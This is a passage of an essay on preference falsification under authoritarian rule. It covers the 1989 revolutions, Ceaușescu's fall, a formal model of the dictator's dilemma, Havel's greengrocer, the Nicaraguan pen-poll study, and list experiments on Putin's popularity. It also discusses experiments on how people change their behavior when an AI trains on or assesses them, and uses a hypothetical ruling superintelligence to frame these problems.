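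The political scientist Susanne Lohmann explains these crowds somewhat differently from Kuran. In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, published in 1994, she studied 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991, which came in five cycles. Kuran's model holds that opposition becomes less risky as a crowd grows, and Lohmann adds that people also learn about the regime from the crowd. Each person has some private experience of how bad the government is, and a surprisingly large turnout shows them that many others have had similar experiences. Someone who had thought the regime tolerable might decide it was worse after seeing a crowd that included moderate and respectable people. Lohmann argues that the regime could not survive once the demonstrations had made this information public, and that the later demonstrations dwindled because people had little left to learn from them.

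The two mechanisms probably worked together, and turnout alone can't separate them. Later surveys don't help much either. The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and two colleagues questioned 1,300 people in Leipzig in late 1990, and many said they had believed that their own participation would make a difference. Lohmann points out that by then they knew the protests had succeeded, so hindsight may have biased their answers.

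She also shows that people can join a revolt without overrating their own influence. In her example, ten people would gain equally from a new regime, and at least three must revolt to bring it about. Each knows what she would lose by revolting, which could be anything from nothing to the full value of the new regime, and joins if the loss is small enough. Depending on what they expect of one another, each person's probability of joining is zero, 3.6% or 28%, and the revolt's corresponding chance of success is zero, about half a percent or 57%. A ruler who knew that all ten wanted him gone, and knew the range of their possible losses, still couldn't tell which of the three cases applied.

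On March 18, 1990, East Germans voted in a free and secret election, with a turnout of 93%. The former ruling party, under a new name, won 16%. An alliance of conservative parties that promised quick unification with West Germany won 48%. The result doesn't measure the ruling party's support in May 1989, when the Wall was still closed and nobody had offered voters quick unification.

The result was just as humbling for New Forum, whose electoral alliance won 3%. In the autumn, crowds had marched through Leipzig demanding that the government legalize New Forum, but most of the marchers evidently did not want its program of a reformed and separate East Germany. Ludwig Mehlhorn, a leading dissident, later admitted that he and his colleagues had been unable to analyze the public mood. The crowds had made clear that they opposed the government but not what they wanted instead, so the dissidents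 misread them much as the government had misread earlier elections.

### The balcony in Bucharest

Tens of thousands of Romanians cheered Nicolae Ceaușescu, their Communist ruler, when he denounced the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in the capital's Palace Square in August 1968. On December 21, 1989, he spoke from a balcony above the same square to condemn the unrest in the city of Timișoara. Party officials had assembled the crowd at short notice. This time people jeered and shouted, and the film of the speech shows his astonishment. He promised higher wages, but this did not quiet them. State television was broadcasting live, so viewers across the country saw the jeering before the picture cut out. He fled by helicopter the next day, and on December 25 soldiers shot him and his wife Elena.

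The crowd that cheered Ceaușescu in 1968 may well have meant it, since defying Moscow was popular. Over the next two decades, crowds at rallies applauded as before, but their reasons changed. If Ceaușescu judged his standing by the applause, he could not have noticed the change.

*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) treats him as a victim of the dilemma in its title, which the economist Ronald Wintrobe named in 1998. Wintrobe argued that the more people have to fear from a ruler, the less willing they are to say anything that might displease him, and so "the less the dictator knows what they are really thinking". He concluded that dictators have more reason to be afraid as they become more powerful.

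Gehlbach and colleagues accept that fear hides discontent but doubt that this necessarily makes the ruler less secure. Repression can also protect him directly, because a large security force can stop a revolt before it spreads. They built a model to find out which effect is stronger, and therefore whether repression makes him safer.

### How repression changes what applause is worth

In the model, the ruler is either popular or unpopular, and nobody knows which. The ruler and the opposition both start with the same probability, *p*, that he is popular. Then they see a public signal, such as the behavior of a crowd. If he is popular, the signal always shows support. If he is unpopular, it still shows support with probability *q*, which rises with repression. In the interpretation the paper suggests, *q* is the falsification rate, which rises because harsher punishments outweigh more people's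 dislike of lying. After seeing support, the probability that the ruler really is popular is

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

Suppose *p* is 0.4. When nobody falsifies, *q* is 0 and the formula gives 1, so a cheering crowd proves that he is popular. The probability drops to 0.57 at *q* = 0.5 and to 0.43 at *q* = 0.9. As *q* approaches 1, it falls back to 0.4, its value before anyone cheered. At *q* = 1 the applause carries no information, because the crowd would have cheered whether or not he was popular.

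The ruler now decides whether to mobilize his security forces. Mobilizing is costly, though less so in a more repressive state, where the forces are already on the payroll. In the model, mobilizing always keeps him in power. If he doesn't, the opposition can make some sacrifice to challenge him, and it wins if he is unpopular. When the signal shows discontent, everyone knows he is unpopular, so he mobilizes.

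A show of support is harder for a ruler to act on. Suppose challenging him is worthwhile for the opposition only if he is more likely than not to be unpopular. At *q* = 0.5, the opposition thinks he is probably popular and leaves him alone, so he is safe without mobilizing. At *q* = 0.9, it thinks he is probably unpopular and will challenge him unless he mobilizes. He can pay for forces he may not need, or save the money and have only a 43% chance of surviving. This choice is the dictator's dilemma as Gehlbach and colleagues define it. It arises only when repression is high enough, which in this example means *q* above two thirds.

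Whether the ruler mobilizes a crowd to show support depends on how repressive the state is. In a very repressive state, he does so because it is easy, though neither he nor the opposition believes the applause is sincere. In a moderately repressive one, he may gamble that the support is real while the opposition gambles that it isn't, but only if he was fairly unlikely to be popular to begin with. Gehlbach and colleagues describe Ceaușescu as a ruler who took this gamble and lost.

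In this model, even a popular ruler may face a challenge, because the opposition can't tell his supporters from people who hate him but cheer anyway. To avoid a challenge, he needs evidence of his popularity that the opposition will find convincing.

A partly competitive election can provide believable evidence that a ruler is popular. The ruler chooses in advance how much to rig it, for example by deciding which candidates may stand and where observers may go. He does best if he always wins when he is popular and wins when he is unpopular as often as he can while keeping a victory believable. With *p* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.9, an unpopular ruler should win about 74% of the time. A victory then raises the probability that he is popular from 43% to 50%, which is just enough to deter a challenge. The election raises his chance of surviving without mobilizing from 43% to 85%.

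A ruler who wins an election learns rather little from it, since he still has an even chance of being unpopular. Losing does reveal that he is unpopular, but usually too late for him to call out the troops. Gehlbach and colleagues mention General Jaruzelski in Poland and General Pinochet in Chile, who both had to step down after losing votes they had allowed. The more repressive the state, the more honest the election has to be to convince anyone, so very repressive rulers seldom find one worth the risk. Ceaușescu allowed only the official front's candidates to stand, so their victory could not have persuaded an opposition that doubted his popularity.

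In the model, a ruler who holds such elections needs less repression if building a repressive state is easy. If it is moderately difficult, he chooses more repression than he would without elections, because he can stifle ordinary complaints and still rely on the vote to keep the opposition quiet. The journal version of the paper, *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025), presents this increase as its paradoxical result.

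The model therefore doesn't support Wintrobe's claim in general. Mobilizing costs less as repression grows, and a ruler who can mobilize at almost no cost is nearly as well off as one who is sure his people love him. A superintelligence with automated police might come close to that limit. It could be perfectly secure while knowing almost nothing about whether people consented to its rule, so its time in power would not be evidence of their consent.

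Human rulers have rarely been able to count on their forces to that extent. Ceaușescu's troops fired on protesters in Timișoara days before the speech, but on December 22 the army changed sides. In East Germany, Dale found army units close to mutiny, reservists who refused to train with special truncheons, and one unit in which no soldier volunteered for duty at demonstrations. Soldiers hide their preferences too, so a ruler has to guess how many will obey an order to shoot, and their show of loyalty at a parade is poor evidence of that.

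### Bias and ignorance

Gehlbach and colleagues treat a ruler as simply popular or unpopular. Their formula has a counterpart for a whole population, which is not in their paper but follows from the same assumptions. Suppose a share *c* of the people truly support the ruler and always express it, while the rest express support with probability *q*. The support he observes is then

c + (1 − c)q

If 97% of people express support, the share who want the ruler (*c*) is 70% when 90% of the others also express support (*q* = 0.90), 40% when *q* is 0.95, and zero when *q* is 0.97. The same 97% could therefore come from a country where most people want the ruler or from one where nobody does. Small changes in the observed figure also produce large changes in *c*.

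| Falsification rate (q) | True support if 96% approve | If 97% approve | If 98% approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 0.97 | impossible | 0% | 33% |

A ruler can misjudge his support through bias or ignorance. He is biased if he takes the 97% at face value, and when *q* is 0.95 he overestimates his support by 57 percentage points. If he understands that people falsify their preferences but doesn't know *q*, he can avoid this bias but remains ignorant of his true support, which could be anywhere from zero to 97%. Ceaușescu on his balcony looks like a biased ruler. Mielke, who had to ask his officers whether a revolt was coming, was closer to an ignorant one.

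Collecting more answers does not reduce this kind of ignorance. With a survey of ten million people, the ruler could estimate very precisely how many express support, but he would learn nothing more about how many mean it. The superintelligence with 94% approval in its surveys has the same problem. If *q* is 0.9, its true support is 40%, but it could not find that out without an estimate of *q* from another source.

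The East German election suggests how high *q* can be. If the ruling party had no more support in May 1989 than the 16% it won the following March, and if 98% of voters really approved the official list, then about 98% of the party's opponents voted for it. Both assumptions are doubtful, since officials inflated the count and opinion changed considerably between the two elections. But *q* would still be 88% if only 90% of voters had approved the list.

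The formula also assumes that no supporter pretends to be an opponent. This is reasonable while a ruler is firmly in control, but not once a revolution is winning and people feel pressure to fake opposition instead of support, as in Iran.

### The greengrocer's window

Rulers spend a lot of effort on displays of loyalty, which is odd if nearly everyone can see that these displays reveal little about support. Václav Havel, the Czech playwright who became his country's president in December 1989, offered an explanation in his essay *The Power of the Powerless* (1978). He imagines the manager of a greengrocer's shop who puts a sign in his window reading "Workers of the world, unite!" The man has probably never thought about whether the world's workers should unite. Head office sent him the sign with the vegetables, and he displays it because everyone does and because refusing could cause trouble.

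In Havel's reading, by displaying the sign the greengrocer shows his superiors, and any potential informers, that he knows what is expected of him and wants to be left in peace. He would be ashamed to display a sign that read "I am afraid and therefore unquestioningly obedient", although it would be more accurate. The official slogan lets him obey without admitting to himself why.

Customers hardly notice his sign, but with the signs in every other window it reminds them what everyone does and what they had better do too. Each shopkeeper helps to frighten the others, including those who care as little about the slogan as he does. Havel writes that if he took the sign down, he would lose his post as manager, his pay would fall, and his children's chances of higher education would be at risk. Joan, the chemistry teacher, ticks "strongly approve" for much the same reason. If others learn how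 people like her answered, her tick may make it harder for them to answer honestly.

In *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999), the political scientist Lisa Wedeen describes a more extreme version in Syria under Hafez al-Assad. Official rhetoric credited Assad with implausible accomplishments, at one point calling him the country's premier pharmacist. Wedeen argues that neither the people who produced such claims nor those who repeated them believed them. Syrians behaved *as if* they revered Assad, which was enough for the regime's purposes.

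Wedeen thinks the absurdity of the claims helped the ruler. A person may repeat a plausible claim because he believes it, but when thousands of people repeat a ridiculous one, they show that the ruler can make them do it. Taking part also makes them complicit, so it is awkward for them to condemn anyone else. The spectacle provided good evidence of obedience but almost none of support, and Wedeen warns scholars against treating the two as the same.

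Her findings complicate Kuran's account of ignorance among citizens. Syrians told one another jokes about the cult and enjoyed films and television comedies that came close to mocking it, so many of them knew that others did not believe in it either. They could not easily learn who would act on their disbelief. The East Germans who told political jokes in 1988 were perhaps in the same position until the Monday marches showed them who would act.

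A ruler can learn about individuals from such displays. If supporters always take part and almost all opponents comply, anyone who refuses must be an opponent. A compulsory display is therefore an efficient way to find the few people brave enough to resist. The greengrocer's superiors would notice an empty window at once, but they could learn almost nothing about opinion in the town from the hundred windows with signs.

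### Moscow, or the men at the top

Many historians would rank hidden preferences low among the causes of 1989. The most common alternative explanation emphasizes the Soviet Union. Soviet tanks had crushed the East German revolt of 1953, and the regime depended on the expectation that they would return if necessary. Gorbachev removed that expectation. Timothy Garton Ash, a historian who stood in many of that year's crowds, argued in The New York Review of Books in 2009 that Gorbachev wanted economic cooperation with West Germany and would not risk it by backing repression in the East. He thinks that under a different Soviet leader, East Germany could have lasted for many years as a miserable and debt-ridden state.

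The comparison with 1953 supports him. Half a million people revealed their discontent that June, so both rulers and citizens knew about it, yet the regime survived another 36 years. Exposing what people privately think does not bring down a government that can still count on an outside army. Soviet policy therefore explains much of why the revolution came in 1989 and why it succeeded, but not why so many people were ready to march or why nobody had realized it. On Kuran's account, Gorbachev made opposition less risky, and the crowds then revealed how many people the risk had deterred.

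Soviet policy explains less about the fall of Romania's regime than about the fall of East Germany's. Ceaușescu had kept his distance from the Soviet Union since the 1960s and had no Soviet troops in his country to rely on. Romanians who had heard on foreign radio about the revolutions elsewhere that autumn may still have drawn courage from them.

In *Uncivil Society* (2009), Stephen Kotkin, a historian of the Soviet Union, argues that, outside Poland, the communist establishments brought down their own system, and that stories about heroic oppositions are largely fiction. He calls East Germany "a Ponzi scheme that fell in a bank run". It had borrowed heavily in the West to pay for consumer goods, and when people stopped believing in it, they abandoned it all at once, without leaders or a plan.

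Garton Ash finds this close to ludicrous. States can carry large debts for decades. People in a bank run want only their own money back, whereas the crowds in Prague called for Havel by name and joined a general strike, which somebody had to organize. He accepts that the debt weighed on the leadership. The men at the top had been falsifying to one another about it. Erich Honecker, the party leader until October 1989, had hidden the scale of the debt from most of his colleagues and perhaps partly from himself. When Krenz replaced him and asked for an honest report, he learned that the country depended on Western credit to the greatest possible extent.

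Kotkin's and Kuran's accounts are more compatible than either man's emphasis suggests. At the end of 1988, Friedrich's institute found that 90% of the young party members it surveyed sympathized with Gorbachev, compared with 82% of non-members, though their own leaders distrusted his reforms. An elite whose members privately doubt the system can collapse as suddenly as a crowd can gather, and for similar reasons. Dale's chronology suggests that the elite's collapse and the growth of the crowds reinforced each other. Officials and soldiers began to waver in public as the marches grew, and signs of wavering encouraged more people to march.

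In Romania it is harder to say what part the crowd played. People often describe the events there as a coup, or as a revolution that insiders stole. In *Uncivil Society*, Kotkin discusses a Romanian film about a provincial television program on whether the local town had a revolution at all. The town counts as having had one only if someone went into the square to protest before 12:08 on December 22, when Ceaușescu's helicopter left Bucharest. One guest insists that he did, but callers say the square was empty.

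## Nicaragua, 1990, and later experiments: how answers change with who is listening

A ruler could learn something about *q*, the falsification rate, by asking similar people the same question in front of different audiences. If only the audience differs and the answers change, some people must be adjusting their answers to suit the listener.

### Three pens

Two survey researchers tried this in Nicaragua shortly before the election of February 25, 1990. The Sandinistas, a left-wing movement, had governed since their revolution in 1979, and President Daniel Ortega was running for re-election. His main opponent was Violeta Chamorro, the candidate of a broad coalition called UNO. She trailed badly in most of the well-regarded polls but won by 54% to 40%, according to Caracas Chronicles' *How We're Like Nicaragua in 1990, and How We're Not* (2012).

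Not every poll was wrong. Envío's *Nicaragua's Poll Wars* (1990), published in the month of the election, sorted the polls into two groups. Four polling organizations gave the Sandinistas a clear lead, while three showed UNO well ahead or about level. Chance alone is unlikely to explain so clear a split. The pollsters may have interviewed different kinds of people, or Nicaraguans may have given different pollsters different answers.

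Katherine Bischoping and Howard Schuman tested the second possibility in *Pens and Polls in Nicaragua* (1992). Their interviewers asked people how they would vote and wrote down the answers with one of three pens. One was marked for the Sandinistas, one for UNO, and the third was neutral. When Leslie Anderson later criticized the study, she assumed that the pens had used colors to mark the two sides. Bischoping and Schuman replied in *Pens, polls, and theories* that they had used capital letters.

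When interviewers used a UNO pen, respondents favored Chamorro, as voters did soon afterwards. When interviewers used a Sandinista pen or a neutral one, respondents favored Ortega.

The neutral pen produced results similar to those from the Sandinista pen. If people had seen an unmarked interviewer as impartial, its results should have been close to the actual vote. Many respondents apparently assumed that a stranger asking about politics was connected to the government, or thought it safer to answer as if he were.

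Comparing a ruler's survey with a seemingly neutral one can therefore fail to reveal falsification. Without the UNO pen, Bischoping and Schuman would have compared only the Sandinista and neutral pens, and could easily have concluded that it hardly mattered who was asking. A superintelligence that governed everyone might make the same mistake if it sent out one survey in its own name and another through an institute it described as independent, and got 94% approval both times. If Joan assumes that the ruler reads everything, she will tick "strongly approve" on both.

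Where people do trust one of the audiences, comparing their answers gives a rough value for *q*. Suppose 60% of people express support for a ruler when an official asks, and 40% when someone from the opposition does. If the answers to the opposition are sincere, a third of the ruler's opponents are falsifying their preferences in front of the official, because 0.4 + (0.6 × ⅓) = 0.6.

The answers behind the 40% may not all have been sincere, though. Some Sandinista voters may have told an interviewer with a UNO pen what they thought he wanted to hear, and some UNO supporters may have hidden their preference even from him. These errors could partly cancel out and leave a total close to the real vote. Nicaragua's free election provided a check on the poll results that a ruler who never allows free elections doesn't have.

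In Washington, the most popular explanation for the failed polls was that Nicaraguans feared what the government would do if it found out they sympathized with the opposition. Envío rejected this, pointing out that Nicaragua had no death squads or systematic abuses like those in El Salvador and Guatemala, where polls had matched the election results. This is a good objection to the claim that people feared for their lives, but people may be cautious for much smaller reasons, as Joan is because of her son's university place. The pen results also don't show whether people were being cautious or courteous, since either could lead someone to agree with the interviewer.

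In a 1994 review summarized by Caracas Chronicles, John Booth found that Ortega looked certain to win only if one considered the question about voting on its own. Answers to other questions in the same surveys contained many hints that support for the Sandinistas was soft. Perhaps respondents were careful with the answer that seemed most dangerous and less careful with the rest.

### What people stopped reading

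People can also adjust to an audience when nobody has asked them anything. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, showing that the US National Security Agency was collecting internet data on a huge scale. In *Chilling Effects*, Jonathon Penney investigated whether people then avoided Wikipedia articles that might make them look suspicious.

Penney took 48 terrorism-related terms that the Department of Homeland Security had told its analysts to look for on social media. He counted monthly visits to the English Wikipedia articles closest to those terms, such as those on al-Qaeda, dirty bombs and jihad, beginning 16 months before the disclosures. Traffic fell immediately after the disclosures, by 20% according to The Intercept (2016) and by almost 30% according to Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real*, possibly because they compare different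 periods. Visits to safer articles, about American security forces, fell much less, according to The Standard's *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations, study finds*. Earlier researchers had found a 5% drop in Google searches for sensitive terms.

This is weaker evidence than the pen experiment, because Penney could not choose which readers heard about the surveillance. Anything else that changed around June 2013 might have affected the numbers. For example, the Boston Marathon bombing that April probably sent people to articles about terrorism, and traffic would have fallen somewhat as that interest faded. The comparison with the safer articles only partly deals with this, since the bombing would have raised interest in them less. Fading interest in the bombing is a weaker explanation for why traffic stayed low for 14 months. Penney also didn't know where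 the readers lived, although Strategic Study India (2016) notes that the United States provides 43% of English Wikipedia's traffic, more than any other country.

If Penney's interpretation is right, people changed what they read only after they learned of the surveillance. The agency had been collecting data before June 2013, but most readers had no idea. A ruler who watches in secret may therefore see fairly natural behavior until people find out, and then more guarded behavior for a long time. Many readers apparently avoided articles on subjects such as jihad, even though an ordinary person probably ran very little risk by looking them up in an encyclopedia.

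### Teaching a machine

A superintelligence would learn from people as well as watch them, and people who know this may try to influence what it learns. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) reported five experiments on whether people try to influence what an AI learns. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

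They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject low ones.

An earlier paper by the same researchers, Treiman, Ho and Kool's *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023), describes two such experiments. Participants played 24 rounds in which a partner offered them between $1 and $6 out of $10, which they could accept or reject. The partner was an AI in half the rounds and another person in the rest. The researchers told one group that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and showed them a picture of a webcam in every round as a reminder. They told the control group nothing about training. Participants received 5% of their earnings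 from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents.

In the first experiment, with 213 people after exclusions, both groups accepted offers of $4 or more equally often, but the group training the AI rejected more offers below $4. The paper's test statistics imply a modest gap of about 0.36 standard deviations. The people training the AI may simply have been trying to get better offers for themselves, since they expected to face it later with more money at stake.

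The second experiment, which recruited 339 people, therefore added a group who learned that only other people would face the AI. This group rejected as many unfair offers as those who expected to face it themselves, and both groups differed from the control group by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. Treiman and colleagues mention that participants could still have hoped for a favor in return, each training a fair AI for the others. They also warn that people might behave differently if more than a few cents were at stake.

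The five experiments in the 2024 paper had the same result. When people who had trained the AI played again later, they kept rejecting unfair offers even though they knew no AI would learn from their choices this time. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behavior had become a habit. If so, a ruler could not restore people's original behavior just by announcing that it had stopped learning from them.

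Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, then made participants give up more money to enforce fairness. In three experiments, participants' responses to offers taught an AI how to respond to offers, including ones that some participants would later make to it. Accepting low offers would have earned them money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them. They rejected unfair offers anyway, which suggests that they were following an intuition about fairness rather than calculating how to earn more.

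The newest experiments limit the finding. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), participants could choose whether to let an AI train on their data and whether to read about how it would do so. Most agreed to the training without reading anything, and they played like people who had never heard of it. In the 2023 experiments, by contrast, the webcam had made the training hard to ignore. Participants who read the information rejected more unfair offers, but fair-minded people may have been more inclined to read it, so the reading didn't necessarily cause the difference. In a second experiment, a long explanation had about the same effect as a short one.

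This behavior is more like voting than preference falsification in the usual sense, because nobody is rewarding or punishing the participants for it. Joan might turn down a tolerable flat from the ruler's housing office because she wants the office to learn to offer everyone something better. A ruler who took her refusal as a measure of what she could live with would overestimate her dissatisfaction. So the error doesn't always overstate approval, and subtracting a fixed amount from every approval figure would not correct it. The 2026 experiments also suggest that a ruler would learn from a mix of people, some trying to teach the ruler and others who had clicked "agree" and forgotten about it.

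### Impressing a machine

People have a more familiar reason to adjust their answers when an AI decides who gets a job or a university place. In 12 studies with 13,342 participants, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025, *AI assessment changes human behavior*) found that people describe themselves as more analytical when they expect an AI to assess them.

In one of these, 513 people imagined applying to a college that would assess how they approached a task. Half read that an AI would assess them, and half that a person would. On a 1-to-7 scale, those facing the AI rated their approach at 6.00 for analysis and 4.20 for intuition, compared with 5.59 and 4.82 for those facing a person. They also thought the AI would give more weight to analytical qualities than a human assessor would. Four replications gave effects between 0.22 and 0.72 standard deviations, and a study of 1,166 Americans, sampled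 to match the national population, gave 0.30. The effect was stronger among younger people, but knowing more about AI made no clear difference.

Another study included people who described themselves without any mention of assessment. They averaged 5.42 for analysis, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for people who expected an AI. Expecting an AI raised the average more than twice as much as expecting a human did. Even 5.42 isn't quite the truth about these people, since they were still filling in a questionnaire for researchers. If an employer had required a score of 6, about 27% of participants would have passed with an AI assessor but failed with a human one.

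These participants were only imagining an application. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), which reviews ways for an AI to learn its users' attitudes to risk, warns that hypothetical choices do not predict actual ones. Goergen and colleagues therefore also used a task with something at stake. People who wanted to join an exclusive pool of research participants ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the analytical attributes add up to between 10, for someone who put them in the top four places, and 26, for someone who put them in the bottom four.

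| People in the study | Median with a human assessor | Median with an algorithm | Median in a third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,789 | 18 | 16 | none |
| 2,321 | 20 | 18 | 20, when people first considered that their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong |
| 2,370 | 20 | 19 | 21, when people first wrote down why it might focus on intuition |
| 2,370 | 20 | 18 | 19, when an algorithm did the early stages and a person decided |

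The third groups' answers show that people were adjusting to what they believed the algorithm favored. Once people in these groups doubted that it favored analysis, they stopped presenting themselves as analytical, and those who had thought about its capacity for intuition presented themselves as slightly more intuitive. Leaving the final decision to a person reduced the effect without removing it.

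The evidence from a real job market is weaker. Goergen and colleagues advertised two event planner jobs on Upwork, a freelancing website, that were identical except that one led applicants to expect an AI assessor. Those applicants rated themselves 4.41 out of 7 for being analytical, compared with 4.02 for the others. But only 278 people applied, and the researchers couldn't guarantee random assignment.

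A governing superintelligence would give people far more reason to guess what it wanted. If Joan thought that it valued calm and rational citizens, she might write her complaint about the school's heating in the tone of an engineer and leave out how angry she was. The ruler would then learn about the heating but not about her anger. It could tell everyone what it really valued, but then they would know better what to imitate. Goergen and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem. European law will require companies to explain how AI systems reach decisions about applicants, and this may itself change how applicants behave. In exploratory results, participants facing an AI also played down their ethical and social concerns, which are presumably among the things a ruler would most need to know.

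### Is it easier to be honest with a machine?

Some evidence suggests that people feel less pressure to make a good impression on a machine than on a person. Treiman and colleagues cite Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal (2022), who found that people cheated more on a coin-tossing task when they reported the result to a machine. They also cite de Melo and colleagues (2016), who found that people feel less guilty about making unfair offers to an AI. If people keep quiet about a ruler mainly because criticism is embarrassing, they might speak more freely to software than to an official.

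But the people in the coin-tossing task used their freedom to lie. In Kuran's model, people seem to lose less integrity by lying to a machine than by lying to a person. Joan might find it harder to tell a kindly official in person that she strongly approves than to tick the box on her phone. If so, an AI ruler would receive more insincere praise than a human ruler with the same powers.

In other experiments, the AI is a partner in a game and not the audience. These bear on this less directly, because people can be less considerate toward a machine and still be careful about what it learns about them. Earlier research found that people cooperate less with machines than with each other. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, an experiment with 1,152 people, reports that this gap closed when the AI behaved fairly. In all five games tested in *Adverse reactions to the use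 of large language models in social interactions*, people made choices that lowered payoffs when they faced an AI. In 2023, however, Treiman and colleagues found that participants treated offers from the AI and from other people much the same, perhaps because they saw only anonymous outlines of both.

A listener's power to act on an answer probably affects the answer more than whether the listener is a machine. In the coin-tossing task, the machine received a report, whereas the assessors in Goergen's studies decided who would get a place. This is a guess, because none of these researchers varied the machine's power while keeping everything else the same. Goergen and colleagues also cite work by Suen and Hung on job interviews, in which AI increased or reduced faking depending on the interface and on whether a human interviewer took part. If the guess is right, people would have stronger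 reasons to adjust their answers to a superintelligence that ran the courts and allocated university places, because it would have much more power than any assessor in these studies.

None of the experiments with machines threatened anyone. Treiman's participants gave up money to behave differently, and Goergen's risked only missing a place they wanted. Fear plausibly explains how the Wikipedia readers behaved, but whether it explains the Nicaraguans' answers is disputed. A ruler who convinced everybody that honest answers were safe might remove the fear, but people would still want to be chosen for things and to teach the ruler how to behave. A list experiment hides who gave which answer, which removes both the personal reward for a pleasing answer and the penalty for an honest one. Someone could still exaggerate a complaint in the hope that the ruler would learn from the total.

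## Russia and China: what surveys find when the question is disguised

A list experiment estimates how many people hold a view without revealing which of them hold it. In an invented example, the superintelligence splits 2,000 people at random into two groups. The first group reads three harmless statements: "I own a bicycle", "I prefer tea to coffee" and "I would like to learn another language". Each person reports how many of the three are true of them, but not which ones, and the average is 1.4. The second group reads the same three statements plus "I want the present ruler to go on governing", and its average is 2.0. Because the split was random, the harmless statements should add about 1.4 to both averages. The remaining 0.6 comes from the fourth statement, so about 60% of people agree with it.

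If Joan is in the second group, owns a bicycle and prefers tea, she can answer "two" without revealing that she left out the ruler. The ruler can now estimate *q*, which it could not do from its approval surveys. If 94% approve when asked directly and 60% approve on the list, then 34 out of every 40 opponents are falsifying their preferences, so *q* is 85%.

List questions give much less precise estimates than direct questions, because most of the variation in people's answers comes from the other items on the list. In the Russian surveys described below, with about 1,600 people, the direct estimate was accurate to within about two percentage points and the list estimate to within about ten. Matching the direct question's precision would take roughly 25 times as many people, which a world ruler could afford but few academics could.

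Randomized response, which dates from a 1965 article by Stanley Warner, uses chance to protect people who answer sensitive questions. In a simple version, Joan tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully whether she wants the ruler replaced. If it lands tails, she says yes regardless. Suppose 700 out of 1,000 people say yes. About 500 of them said yes because they got tails, so the other 200 came from the 500 who answered truthfully, which means about 40% want the ruler replaced. Joan's yes raises the probability that she wants the ruler replaced only from 40% to 57%. But a no would prove that she doesn't, so nervous people are tempted to say no even when the coin tells them to say yes. Shen and Truex (2020), in *In Search of Self-Censorship*, note that indirect techniques like this have had problems in practice and are difficult to use in many countries at once.

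Both methods protect Joan only while nobody can work out her true answer. A ruler who filmed the coin would know whether her answer was her own, and one who knew about her bicycle and her tea could subtract them from her total. Even without such knowledge, a total of zero or four reveals her answer. Interviewers in China have seen people count list items on their fingers, which can also reveal their answers.

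### Putin and Castro

Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2015), in *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, used list experiments to check Vladimir Putin's approval ratings. They ran these in two national surveys by the Levada Center, a well-regarded Russian polling organization, in January and March 2015. One list named three party leaders of the time, and the other named Stalin, Brezhnev and Yeltsin. Half the respondents saw lists that also included Putin.

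*Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by the same researchers, gives the January averages. People who saw only the three party leaders supported 1.11 of them on average, and people who also saw Putin supported 1.92 of the four. The difference puts his support at 81%. When interviewers asked directly, 86% said they supported him. All four list estimates in 2015 fell between 79% and 81%.

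A frightened opponent might still lie when shown a list of politicians, since answering "none" would reveal that he does not support Putin. About a third of those whose list included Putin said they supported exactly one of the four politicians. If all of them really supported nobody, Putin's support would be only about 45%. That assumption is very pessimistic, because it implies that nobody supported only Putin.

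Lists can also make a politician look less popular than he is. People may undercount when a list is longer, or Putin's name may make the others look worse by comparison. Frye and colleagues call this artificial deflation, and they tested for it with a placebo list that added Fidel Castro's name. Russians had no obvious reason to lie about him, yet 60% supported him when asked directly, while the list produced an estimate of only 51%. That gap was about as large as Putin's. In the journal version, *Is Putin's popularity real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017), the researchers concluded that Putin's ratings "largely reflect the attitudes of Russian citizens".

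They returned to the question in November 2020, three months after the security services poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and ran further surveys after his arrest in January 2021. By March 2021 the gaps were much wider, for Castro as well as for Putin.

| Survey | Politician | Direct question | List experiment | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Putin | 88% | 79–80% | 8–9 |
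| March 2015 | Castro | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| March 2021 | Putin | 63% | 40–44% | 19–23 |
| March 2021 | Castro | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| June 2021 | Putin | 69% | 46–48% | 21–23 |
| June 2021 | Brezhnev | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| June 2021 | Grudinin, a Communist candidate | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| June 2022 | Putin | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| June 2022 | Castro | 54% | 40% | 14 |

Frye and colleagues judge that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they say they cannot be definitive. Taken alone, his figures imply that about a fifth of Russians were pretending to support him. But the same reasoning implies that a similar share were pretending to support Castro and Brezhnev, who were both dead, and they find this implausible.

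In June 2022 the researchers also tried lists that put the politician's name among statements about everyday habits, such as reading more than one newspaper a week. The gaps grew to 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro, so the problem was not limited to lists of politicians. The researchers don't know what causes the deflation or why it increased. Interviewers had switched from paper to tablets since 2015, which may have mattered. Careless answering is another possibility, but it should pull every estimate toward 50%, whereas the lists lowered the estimate for Castro from 56% to 34% and for Grudinin from 30% to 18%.

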